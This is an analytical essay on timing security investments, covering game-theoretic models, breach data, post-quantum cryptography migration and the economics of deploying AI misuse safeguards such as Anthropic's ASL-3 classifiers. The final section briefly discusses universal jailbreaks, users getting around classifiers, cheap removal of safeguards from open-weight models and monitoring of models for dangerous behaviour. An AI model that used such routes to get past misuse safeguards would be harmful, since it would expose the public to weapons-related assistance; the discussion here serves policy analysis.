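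When defences require a large upfront payment, Böhme and Moore find that moderate uncertainty leads the defender to buy more of them in advance. In the real-options models, by contrast, sunk costs favour waiting. The results probably differ because Böhme and Moore's defender is fairly sure to need many of the defences eventually, so buying them late mainly leaves fewer rounds to benefit from the payment.

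Defenders can also learn about weaknesses without being attacked. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to secure software engineering before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. In Böhme and Moore's example, cutting the standard deviation from $4,000 to $1,000 would raise the reacting defender's net benefit from about $5,500 to $8,100 a round, so the information gained from secure engineering could by itself be worth up to $2,600 a round.

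Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, and they note that a policy response may be needed where others bear the losses. If criminals take over a firm's computers to send spam, for example, the firm may have little reason to respond quickly even though the total harm is large.

### How often to renew protection

In the iterated weakest link, the defender notices every successful attack, but *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which takeovers are hidden. Two players compete for a resource such as a password, a cryptographic key or a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move. For example, the defender resets a password and the attacker steals the new one. A player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each tries to maximise the time it controls the resource, minus the cost of its moves.

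Suppose the defender renews its control every *x* days and the attacker takes over every *y* days, both starting at a random time. Let *k* be the cost of a renewal, measured in days of control. If *x* is no longer than *y*, the attacker moves between two given renewals with probability *x*/*y*, and then holds the resource for half of that interval on average. The defender's net benefit per day is therefore

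1 − *x*/(2*y*) − *k*/*x*

A longer interval gives the attacker more time but costs the defender less. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

*x* = √(2*ky*)

If takeovers become four times as frequent, the defender should renew only twice as often. For a renewal that costs two days of control, the results are:

| Attacker takes over every | Best renewal interval | Time lost to the attacker | Defender's net benefit |
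|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 20 days | 10% | 80% |
| 25 days | 10 days | 20% | 60% |
| 9 days | 6 days | 33% | 33% |
| 4 days | 4 days | 50% | 0 |
| Less than 4 days | Give up | 100% | 0 |

The defender should give up when the attacker takes over more often than every 2*k* days, because a renewal then brings less than *k* days of control on average. In practice, it would have to move its valuable material elsewhere or find a way to renew with fewer resources. Van Dijk and colleagues see great potential in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a company can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

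### Driving the attacker out

The same calculation applies to the attacker. If a takeover costs as much as *c* days of control are worth and the defender renews more often than every 2*c* days, a takeover brings in less than it costs, so the attacker does best to stop.

Suppose each renewal uses resources worth two days of control to the defender, and each takeover uses resources worth ten days of control to the attacker. The game then has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, with renewals every 20 days and takeovers every 100. The attacker is in control 10 per cent of the time, which only offsets the resources it uses, and the defender's net benefit is 80 per cent. But if the defender publicly commits to renewing slightly more often than every 20 days, the attacker stays away and the defender's net benefit rises to almost 90 per cent. The defender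 gains because the attacker knows the schedule and expects the defender to keep to it.

A defender who can commit in this way should drive the attacker out unless a renewal costs more than about 1.87 times as much as a takeover. Without commitment, the defender gets no net benefit in equilibrium if its renewals cost at least as much as the attacker's takeovers.

An attacker may also learn when the defender last renewed. For example, someone who has stolen a password notices when it stops working. If the schedule is regular, this attacker can strike just after each renewal and hold the resource nearly all the time. In the example, the defender would have to renew more often than every ten days to drive the attacker out, which would lower the defender's net benefit to just under 80 per cent. With a slower regular schedule, the defender would keep renewing but control the resource for almost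 none of the time.

Irregular renewals reduce this problem. If a renewal is equally likely at every moment, the time of the last one does not help the attacker predict the next. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, a fixed pause followed by a random wait worked even better, raising the defender's net benefit from 75 to 86 per cent when a renewal cost 5 and a takeover cost 20.

FlipIt fits attacks whose harm stops when the defender regains control. It fits data theft less well, because resetting a password does not undo the copying of files, and even a short takeover can do all the damage the attacker wants. The basic game also assumes that every takeover succeeds immediately and that the attacker never grows stronger.

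### Time to break in, detect and repair

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) adds three delays. Protection time is how long an attack takes to succeed, detection time is how long the defender takes to discover a completed attack, and reaction time is how long the defender takes to restore a safe state. The defender checks the system at regular intervals, can find only completed attacks, and resets the system only after finding one.

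Against a slow attacker, the best interval between checks follows the same square-root rule as in FlipIt, with the cost of a check in place of the cost of a renewal. If a check costs five days of control and attacks come every 90 days, the defender should check every 30 days. Detection and reaction times do not change this interval, but each extra day of either gives the attacker another day of control per attack. A longer protection time does not increase the defender's share of control against a slow attacker, but it is the only thing that helps when the defender checks much less often than the attacker strikes.

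Another numerical example has a protection time of 3 days, a detection time of 10 and a reaction time of 1. The defender's payoff falls by the equivalent of 5 days of control for each check and 10 for each reset, and the attacker's falls by half a day for each attack. Farhang and Grossklags report an equilibrium with an attack every 14.9 days and a check every 28.9 days. By their formula, however, the defender controls the system for only 36 per cent of the time, while the deductions for checks and resets equal 52 per cent. Each check and reset together deduct 15 days and restore only about 10.5 days of control. The defender could reduce its loss by checking less often and avoid it by giving up, so this is not an equilibrium if the defender can make those choices.

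### What incident records can support

To find realistic values for these delays, Farhang and Grossklags examined the VERIS Community Database, a collection of 5,856 reports of publicly disclosed breaches up to 2016. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malicious software, but only 150 gave an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, ranging from 10 hours to six years. Victims discovered 23 per cent of these attacks within 20 days and about a third within 60.

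Only five reports gave an exact time for how long the attackers took to remove data. Four of these also gave a specific discovery time, and in all four the attackers had removed the data before the victim noticed. In one case removal took 7 days and discovery took 10, and in another removal took two months and discovery took a year.

The reported containment times average about 10 days over 58 incidents, but many are shorter than the discovery time for the same incident. This should be impossible, because the database measures both from the first compromise. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many contributors reported how long the clean-up took instead, and they consider the timing data insufficient for robust conclusions.

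The records support the rough claim that victims often take months to notice a breach. The true average may well be longer, since the database cannot include breaches that nobody has discovered. But the records do not show how often an attacker would return to a given target, which a defender needs to know to choose a renewal interval. The square-root rule tolerates large errors in this estimate. In the FlipIt example, a defender who expects takeovers every 100 days when they come every 25 will renew every 20 days instead of every 10, which reduces its net benefit from the best possible 60 per cent to 50 per cent.

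### Do early buyers suffer fewer breaches?

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared security investments that organisations made before a breach with those they made in response to one. They studied 2,386 American healthcare organisations using data from 2005 to 2009. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate of breaches.

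When investment was measured in money, each additional unit of early investment was associated with a 4 per cent lower breach rate, compared with 0.2 per cent for reactive investment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The amounts were estimated from typical prices and the size of the organisation, not taken from accounts. Early investment was also associated with smaller breaches and lower notification costs, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, concludes that early investment gives hospitals better protection at lower cost.

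The benefit was much smaller where the law pushed organisations to invest. Kwon and Johnson's estimates imply that, in these cases, each unit of early investment was associated with a breach rate only about 0.9 per cent lower. This may be because such organisations buy what the rules require instead of studying their own threats.

The contrast between early and reactive spending is also less certain than it looks. If their errors are independent, the two estimates differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Finding a significant effect for only one kind of spending does not establish that the two effects differ.

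Better-run organisations may invest earlier and also train their staff better, keep their software up to date and choose more careful suppliers. Kwon and Johnson correct for self-selection and control for factors such as size and IT equipment, but these adjustments may not capture management quality. Organisations that invest reactively have already suffered a breach, so this group probably includes more weak or attractive targets. If they then improve their monitoring, they may find and report more breaches even as their security gets better.

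Breaches lead firms to spend. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed firms over eight years and found that IT investment and data breaches influenced each other. Its results also suggest that security measures may achieve little unless the firm becomes more aware of security at the same time.

Share prices give some support to reactive investment. An event study measures how far a share's return around an announcement differs from the return expected given the wider market's movement. By this measure, investors responded well to reactive investments meant to improve security and to proactive investments meant to bring in business. But these returns reflect what investors expect a firm to earn and don't show whether it later suffers fewer breaches. After a breach, a firm's share price may also rise simply because the investment reassures investors.

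The healthcare results fit poorly with the iterated weakest link model, in which reactive spending should be well targeted because every reactive purchase blocks an attack that has just worked. The near-zero effect may mean that attackers quickly found another way in, that the breached organisations were weaker from the start, or that real organisations learn less from a breach than defenders in the model do. Kwon and Johnson's data do not show which explanation is right.

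### When reacting is sound

Like wait-and-see budgeting, repairing whatever attackers hit works only if the defender can survive the first successful attack. In Böhme and Moore's example with a standard deviation of $1,000, the nine initial defences leave about a 93 per cent chance that at least one profitable attack is still open. The defender can accept this because each attack costs only 2.5 per cent of the asset's value, but the same policy would be reckless if one attack could destroy the asset. The first attack may also be large, since attackers may save an exploit for high stakes.

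The defender must also notice the attack. Suppose a protection costs $100,000, and a breach costs $10,000 a day until the firm discovers it and buys the protection. If discovery takes 10 days, the breach costs as much as the protection, and waiting is cheaper if the chance of facing an attacker is below 50 per cent. If discovery takes 198 days, the average in the VERIS reports, waiting is cheaper only if that chance is below 5 per cent. A firm that would never notice a breach cannot rely on one to prompt the purchase.

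A reactive policy can make attacks harder to notice. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organisations that invest in their capacity to respond only after incidents become more frequent, severe or costly. They therefore build that capacity later, and a self-reinforcing cycle can leave managers unaware of the risk. For example, an organisation with few analysts may detect few incidents and take the low count as a reason not to hire more.

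A defender that plans to react to attacks should therefore invest in detection in advance, even if it delays other defences. The same applies to an AI company that plans to update its classifiers after users find ways around them.

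## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

A defender can react only to attacks it notices, and an intelligence service that copies encrypted internet traffic leaves no sign of having done so. It cannot read the copies today, but it can keep them until a new kind of computer or a mathematical discovery breaks the encryption. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told congressional staff in November 2026 that policymakers often fund security only after an incident, and that "if we do that in this case, we lose," according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

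Security specialists call this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later". A US executive order of June 2026 warned that foreign actors may already be using it, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). In December the US National Security Agency (NSA) went further and stated that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

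Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key cryptography, which has two main uses. In key exchange, two computers that share no secret agree on a key over an open line and then encrypt their data with it. Senders also use digital signatures to prove that a message or software update is genuine. The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, though as far as the public knows, nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these problems with others that researchers believe are too hard for both ordinary and quantum computers.

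### Why a later defence does not help

An eavesdropper who has recorded both the key exchange and the data can later work out the key and read the data. Switching to better encryption in the meantime protects only new messages. The harm therefore depends on the encryption used when a message is sent, even if it occurs years later.

Unlike stockpiled exploits, recordings of encrypted data lose value only as the secrets in them go stale, and some secrets never do. As Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out, a bank customer cannot replace a stolen face or fingerprint. The attacker also loses no chance to strike by waiting, so it should store any data that might one day be worth more than it costs to store. The defender therefore has to guess when the attacker will be able to decrypt the data, rather than when it will choose to strike.

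Digital signatures differ from encryption because a forger can do nothing until a quantum computer can break them. An organisation that replaces its signatures the day before that happens loses nothing. The exception is equipment whose built-in method of checking signatures can't be updated. If such a device is bought today for 15 years of service, a break at any time in those 15 years exposes it, just as it would expose an encrypted letter sent today that must stay secret for 15 years.

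### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the timing problem into a short formula. Let *X* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years that migration to new encryption will take, and *Z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. An organisation that starts today is too late to protect all its data if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

If data must stay secret for *X* years and an organisation needs *Y* years from now to migrate to new encryption, the last data sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year *X* + *Y*. With *X* = 10 and *Y* = 5, the organisation is already late if quantum computers can break the old encryption within 15 years.

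An organisation that is too late to protect all its data can still reduce its losses by replacing its encryption sooner. Suppose the break comes in year 12. Data sent in the first two years will no longer be sensitive by then, but data sent in years three to five still will be, and the attacker will be able to read it. Finishing in three years instead of five would cut the loss from three years of traffic to one.

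*Y* is the only one of the three numbers that the organisation can change much, and it tends to be large. Past changes of encryption were simpler but still took more than a decade, according to MeriTalk. Organisations also needed post-quantum standards before they could start this migration in earnest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first three in August 2024, roughly eight years after it began work on them, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*.

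### When the date of the break is uncertain

Nobody knows *Z*, so an organisation has to work with probabilities. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability that the break comes within *z* years. Let *h* be the harm if the attacker reads one year's traffic while it is still sensitive, and *c* the amount the organisation saves by starting a year later. If it plans to start *s* years from now, another year's delay leaves one more year of traffic unprotected, and the attacker will read that traffic in time with a probability of about *F*(*s* + *X* + *Y*). The organisation should therefore start as soon as

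*F*(*s* + *X* + *Y*) ≥ *c*/*h*

For signatures, *X* is zero and *h* is the harm from a year of forgeries.

The numbers that follow are invented and are not a forecast. Migration takes five years and costs $20 million, so at 5 per cent interest a year's delay saves $1 million. The harm is $10 million for each year of traffic, which means that the organisation should start once the relevant probability reaches 10 per cent. If the break is equally likely at any time within the range shown, the best starting dates are:

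| What needs protection | Break 5 to 25 years away | Break 0 to 30 years away | Break 2 to 22 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | In 2 years | 2 years ago | 1 year ago |
| Data secret for 3 years | 1 year ago | 5 years ago | 4 years ago |
| Data secret for 10 years | 8 years ago | 12 years ago | 11 years ago |

In the first two columns, the break is 15 years away on average. An organisation whose data must stay secret for ten years should have started replacing its encryption eight years ago, because even a small chance of an early break outweighs the savings from delay. If it put the 15-year average into Mosca's inequality, it would wrongly conclude that starting today is just in time.

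Greater uncertainty brings the starting date forward here, whereas in the threshold formula for firms it was a reason to wait. The difference is that protection bought after bad news arrives comes too late for data already sent. If an organisation with ten-year secrets learns in year eight that the break will come in year twelve, an attacker may already hold six years of traffic that will still be sensitive. (With savings from delay worth more than half of the harm, greater uncertainty would again favour waiting.)

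### The case for waiting

An organisation that switches early to quantum-resistant methods may have to switch again, because these methods are young and some have already failed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic estimated that the attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The newsletter qtonicquantum reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public disclosure, although it had passed two rounds of expert review. They had known of the attack since June.

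HAWK was only a candidate, so nobody had to replace it in working systems. Some reported threats also turn out to be false. The security company Keyfactor describes an argument that seemed to threaten several lattice-based schemes, including two of NIST's standards. About two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that the argument could not lead to an efficient attack. An organisation that changed its encryption after every such report would waste a lot of money.

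The risk of a second change fits easily into the starting rule. Let *K* be the cost of migration, *r* the interest rate, *w* the yearly chance that researchers find a serious weakness in the new scheme, and *a* the cost of a second change as a share of the first. A year's delay then saves roughly

*c* = *rK* + *waK*

With the same invented numbers and a break 5 to 25 years away, the best starting dates become:

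| Yearly chance of a serious weakness | Cost of a second change | Data secret for 10 years | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 years ago | In 2 years |
| 5% | Same as the first | 6 years ago | In 4 years |
| 10% | Same as the first | 4 years ago | In 6 years |
| 10% | One fifth of the first | 7.2 years ago | In 2.8 years |

Even a 10 per cent yearly chance of failure would not justify further delay for secrets that must be kept for ten years. It would justify waiting another four years for signatures, but most of the reason to wait disappears if the second change is cheap.

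### Keeping the option to change again

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting operations. This agility lowers *a*. Vought's guidance for American agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), gives some ways to achieve it. Programmers can keep the choice of algorithm in a settings file instead of building it into the program, and use software libraries that accept new algorithms as add-ons. Two computers can also negotiate which algorithm to use, as long as an attacker cannot make them choose a weak one.

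Agility cannot protect data already sent under a scheme that later fails, but a hybrid scheme, which combines an old method with a new one, can protect data if only one of the two fails. In a hybrid key exchange, the two computers agree on one secret by each method and derive the final key from both, so an attacker has to break both methods to read the data. If the old method has a 50 per cent chance of failing while the data are sensitive, the new one has a 10 per cent chance, and the two failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 5 per cent. Because the old method stays in place, a hasty switch to a hybrid should not leave an organisation less secure than before.

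Hybrids send little extra data. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with ML-KEM-768, one version of NIST's new standard, and 64 bytes for the elliptic-curve method X25519, so adding X25519 to ML-KEM-768 increases the data by less than 3 per cent. The larger drawback is complexity, and Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Browsers nevertheless use this hybrid routinely. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that 52 per cent of the secure connections Firefox opens already have post-quantum protection, and that the rest lack it mainly because web servers do not support it.

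Some hardware is expensive to change a second time. The NSA therefore wants agencies to prioritise quantum-resistant signatures for firmware, the software built into devices, and to leave spare memory and processing power for later algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The NSA list presented by Stern (2026) includes LMS and XMSS for firmware signatures, which rely on older and better-understood mathematics than the lattice schemes. That seems right, since a buyer who cannot change later should give up more now for durability.

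### Official deadlines

Vought's memorandum of 24 June 2026, which carries out the executive order for civilian agencies, requires them to move their most important and most exposed systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures in 2031. Their remaining systems have until 2035. National security systems follow separate rules that require all new purchases to be quantum-resistant from 2027, according to Mondaq. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks organisations to have a plan by 2028, complete their highest-priority migrations by 2031 and finish by 2035, as ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports.

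Key exchange comes before signatures in the American schedule, as Mosca's inequality would suggest. But the 2030 deadline still leaves long-lived secrets exposed. Vought writes that a quantum computer able to break current encryption may arrive in the coming decade. If it arrives in mid-2036, the old encryption will have protected data sent at the end of 2030 for only five and a half years.

Google set an earlier target of 2029 and said it would prioritise authentication, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). It probably chose authentication because that change needs more lead time. Hybrid key exchange is already widely used, but no publicly trusted authority yet issues post-quantum certificates, the signed documents that prove a website's identity.

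### The lattice results of 30 November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions used in much of post-quantum cryptography. An unreleased Claude model found the results. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose regular pattern keeps keys small. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly with problem size than the exponential time of earlier methods. ML-KEM and NIST's main signature standard, ML-DSA, both rely on structured lattices.

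The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either ML-KEM or ML-DSA, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At the sizes in use, it needs more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions. This is because the new algorithm's advantage appears as the building blocks of the lattice get larger, but the designers of both standards fixed the block size at 256 and raise security by adding more blocks, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. The panel expects improved versions of the attack soon.

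In the starting rule, this result raises *w*, the chance that the new scheme will need replacing, but does not change *F*, because it does not affect RSA or elliptic curves. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Anthropic said that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raise its confidence in unstructured ones. A higher *w* would normally favour delay, but the panel advised against it because breaking existing systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, together with hybrids, agility and new standards built on other mathematics.

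The date of the break may also have moved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper of 23 November used AI to make the theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient. If the attack now needs a smaller quantum computer, *F* is higher at every date.

### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The same day, the NSA and two other American agencies confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. These discoveries are separate from the lattice papers. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to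 pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical director, described the discovery behind the concern as new and valid. It also reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit such research to small teams working closely with the agency.

Mozilla says it has not been told the details, but it understands that someone has made a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. It assumes that a well-resourced state might now be able to break such a system. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reported that outside cryptographers pointed to the elliptic curve P-256, but that Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, saw no sign that browser makers believe a practical break exists.

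If Mozilla's assumption is right, *Z* could be close to zero for some targets even without a quantum computer. If the organisation in the example gives this a one-in-ten chance, *F* is at least 10 per cent at every date, so the organisation should start replacing its signatures now instead of in two years. A state that can break the old system, or that steals the method from an AI company, could also immediately start reading the encrypted traffic it has recorded. The threat is narrow, however, because such a state would probably spend the effort on valuable targets. *h* is therefore much smaller for a small shop than for a defence ministry, although *F* is the same.

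Browser makers are already moving away from P-256. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. The lead time of three and a half months is short but feasible, because most authorities already use stronger keys of the older kinds. Mozilla is also giving the stronger curve P-384 priority over P-256 for connections that cannot use the hybrid. This may help against the new discovery, but a quantum computer would break P-384 too. For some parts of Firefox, Mozilla is still deciding whether to make this interim change or go straight to post-quantum methods and avoid a second change.

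One set of findings concerns the lattice half of the usual hybrid, and the other may concern the elliptic-curve half. The hybrid still protects data if only one half is broken. But the estimate of a 5 per cent chance of failure assumed that the two halves would fail independently, which is harder to defend when the same AI models are searching for weaknesses in both.

NIST responded to both developments on 3 December. After reviewing Anthropic's research, it reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards. This suggests that NIST sees little increase in *w*. According to Biometric Update, it also announced a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms but gave no dates. An organisation gains little by waiting for those dates, since the new deadlines will be earlier than its current ones.

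## Turning on AI misuse safeguards before they are known to be needed

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from an AI model. Anthropic turned on misuse safeguards for Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, when it launched the model in May 2025, without having determined that the model needed them. An AI company that puts filters on a model can later switch them off and stop paying for them, whereas an organisation that replaces its encryption cannot get its money back if the old encryption turns out to have been safe.

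The safeguards belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the capability threshold for these safeguards if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the launch that the policy requires ASL-3 if a model has reached this threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

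Anthropic had found the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold to launch with weaker protections. But it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold soon. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next top model stronger protections, whether or not the model had been shown to need them by then. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, did not come near the threshold.

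The main safeguard is a group of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Their chief purpose is to make it harder to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past all of a model's safeguards. Experts had told Anthropic that AI would add to the danger mostly by helping with long projects over many conversations. The ASL-3 measures therefore do not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and they leave out narrower jailbreaks and misuse unrelated to these weapons. (ASL-3 also includes security controls against theft of the model itself.)

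Anthropic said that running the classifiers takes a moderate amount of extra computing. They also block some legitimate requests, although vetted organisations can get exemptions. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

### The chance of danger at which protection pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards cost 1 a month in computing and blocked requests, and that a dangerous model without them causes an expected harm of 30 a month. Tests will eventually show whether the model is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that it is, a month of protection costs 1 and avoids an expected harm of 30*p*. Protecting the model while the tests continue is worthwhile if

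30*p* > 1, or *p* > 3.3 per cent

The length of the tests doesn't affect whether the company should use safeguards while it waits for the results, because the cost of safeguards and the harm they avoid both grow in proportion to the waiting time. Its choice won't affect what it does after the results, when it will use safeguards only if the model is dangerous. If *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 20 per cent and the tests take three months, protecting the model during the tests costs 3, while leaving it unprotected causes an expected harm of 18.

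In the earlier example, where protection cost 60, waiting mainly saved the defender from paying for protection against a threat that turned out to be absent. A company that turns on a removable safeguard can still turn it off later, and loses only what the safeguard cost while it was on. Leaving a dangerous model unprotected is the irreversible choice, because the company cannot take back the help that the model has given. So a company that expects better information later has a reason to turn the safeguard on now and decide then whether to keep it.

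This depends on having the safeguards ready. If building them costs 20 and they turn out to be unnecessary, the company cannot recover the 20. Let *g* be the probability that a later model will need them even if this one does not. With three months of tests, and ignoring interest, the company should build and use them at once if

20(1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) + 3 < 90*p*

The table gives the break-even probability for this and some other changes:

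| Situation | Protect if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Safeguards already built, and they stop all the harm | 3.3% |
| They stop only half of the harm | 6.7% |
| They block so much useful work that they cost 10 a month | 33% |
| They still have to be built, and no later model will need them | 21% |
| They still have to be built, and a later model has a 90 per cent chance of needing them | 5.4% |

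The last two rows help explain Anthropic's decision. It expected to need the safeguards soon anyway, so building them for Opus 4 mostly meant spending the money earlier.

The time safeguards take to build is another reason to start early. If they take four months, a company that starts only after bad test results leaves the model unprotected for seven months instead of three, unless it withdraws the model. The 21 per cent in the table then falls to about 10 per cent. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, argues more broadly that some defences against AI-assisted biological attacks will take years to build and test, so waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap.

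The harm of 30 a month is the least well-supported number in the calculation. If it were 3, the chance of danger would have to be above 33 per cent to justify the safeguards, and if it were 300, 0.33 per cent would be enough. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence, since successful biological attacks are very rare and nobody has used AI to carry out one of the feared kind. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), it is hard to test how much a model would help with a whole attack, because getting information is only one small step in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when the safeguards impose a small enough burden to be worthwhile over a wide range of guesses about the harm.

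The argument applies to models that stay on the company's own computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, it can no longer enforce safeguards on the copies. RAND researchers found that the open-weight models they tested were nearly as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so uncertainty about a model's danger is a reason to delay its release.

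### Practice as a return on early use

In most models of waiting, the defender gets new information whether or not it has invested. But a company learns some things about a safeguard only by running it, such as how many ordinary users it obstructs. Anthropic gave this as a reason for acting early, since it expected to have to refine the protections and wanted to start doing so. Before the launch, it had paid outside researchers to look for weaknesses in the new classifiers while running them on Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not need the protection.

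Using safeguards early can be worth the cost even if the current model is certainly harmless, because practice can make them work better on later models. Suppose that three months of use would cost 3 and raise the share of harm that the safeguards stop from 80 to 90 per cent. On a later dangerous model, this improvement would prevent a harm of 3 a month, or 18 over six months. Early use is then worth its cost if the chance that the later model is dangerous exceeds one in six.

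Anthropic's experience with a later model, Claude Fable 5, suggests how much there is to learn. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company launched the model with safeguards that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it replaced the classifier with a more precise one, which reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the diversions at launch had therefore been unnecessary. Fable 5 still diverts questions in fields such as virology and toxicology, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their work.

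The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the classifier was better. Suppose that users gain 100 units of value a month from the model and that 5 of these come from biology. Users would then lose 10 units from two months of broad blocking, but 200 from a two-month delay. A crude safeguard can therefore be worthwhile if the company replaces it quickly. But even after long practice with earlier classifiers, Anthropic did not have a precise one ready for Fable 5, which needed protection against more kinds of biological work.

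### Rules set in advance and judgement at the time

A threshold rule such as Anthropic's pushes a company to build safeguards before its models reach the threshold, because missing safeguards would delay a launch. Anthropic (2026) reported that this had worked for ASL-3, leading it to develop better classifiers, and that it had met the standard at reasonable cost. Some other companies had introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

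The rule worked less well for determining whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

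A company may therefore never get the news that would let it remove its safeguards. The case for turning them on is just as strong, since protection is worth its monthly cost as long as *p* stays above the break-even level. But "temporary" safeguards may become permanent, and the company should weigh their burden on users with that in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons.

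OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. An internal group advises on the safeguards and the company's leaders decide. In July 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's judgement thus led to much the same result as Anthropic's rule about uncertain cases.

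OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence again in August 2026, when it halted work on its coming model Astra until it had tightened security. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary signs that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. One of these precautions, new monitoring for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

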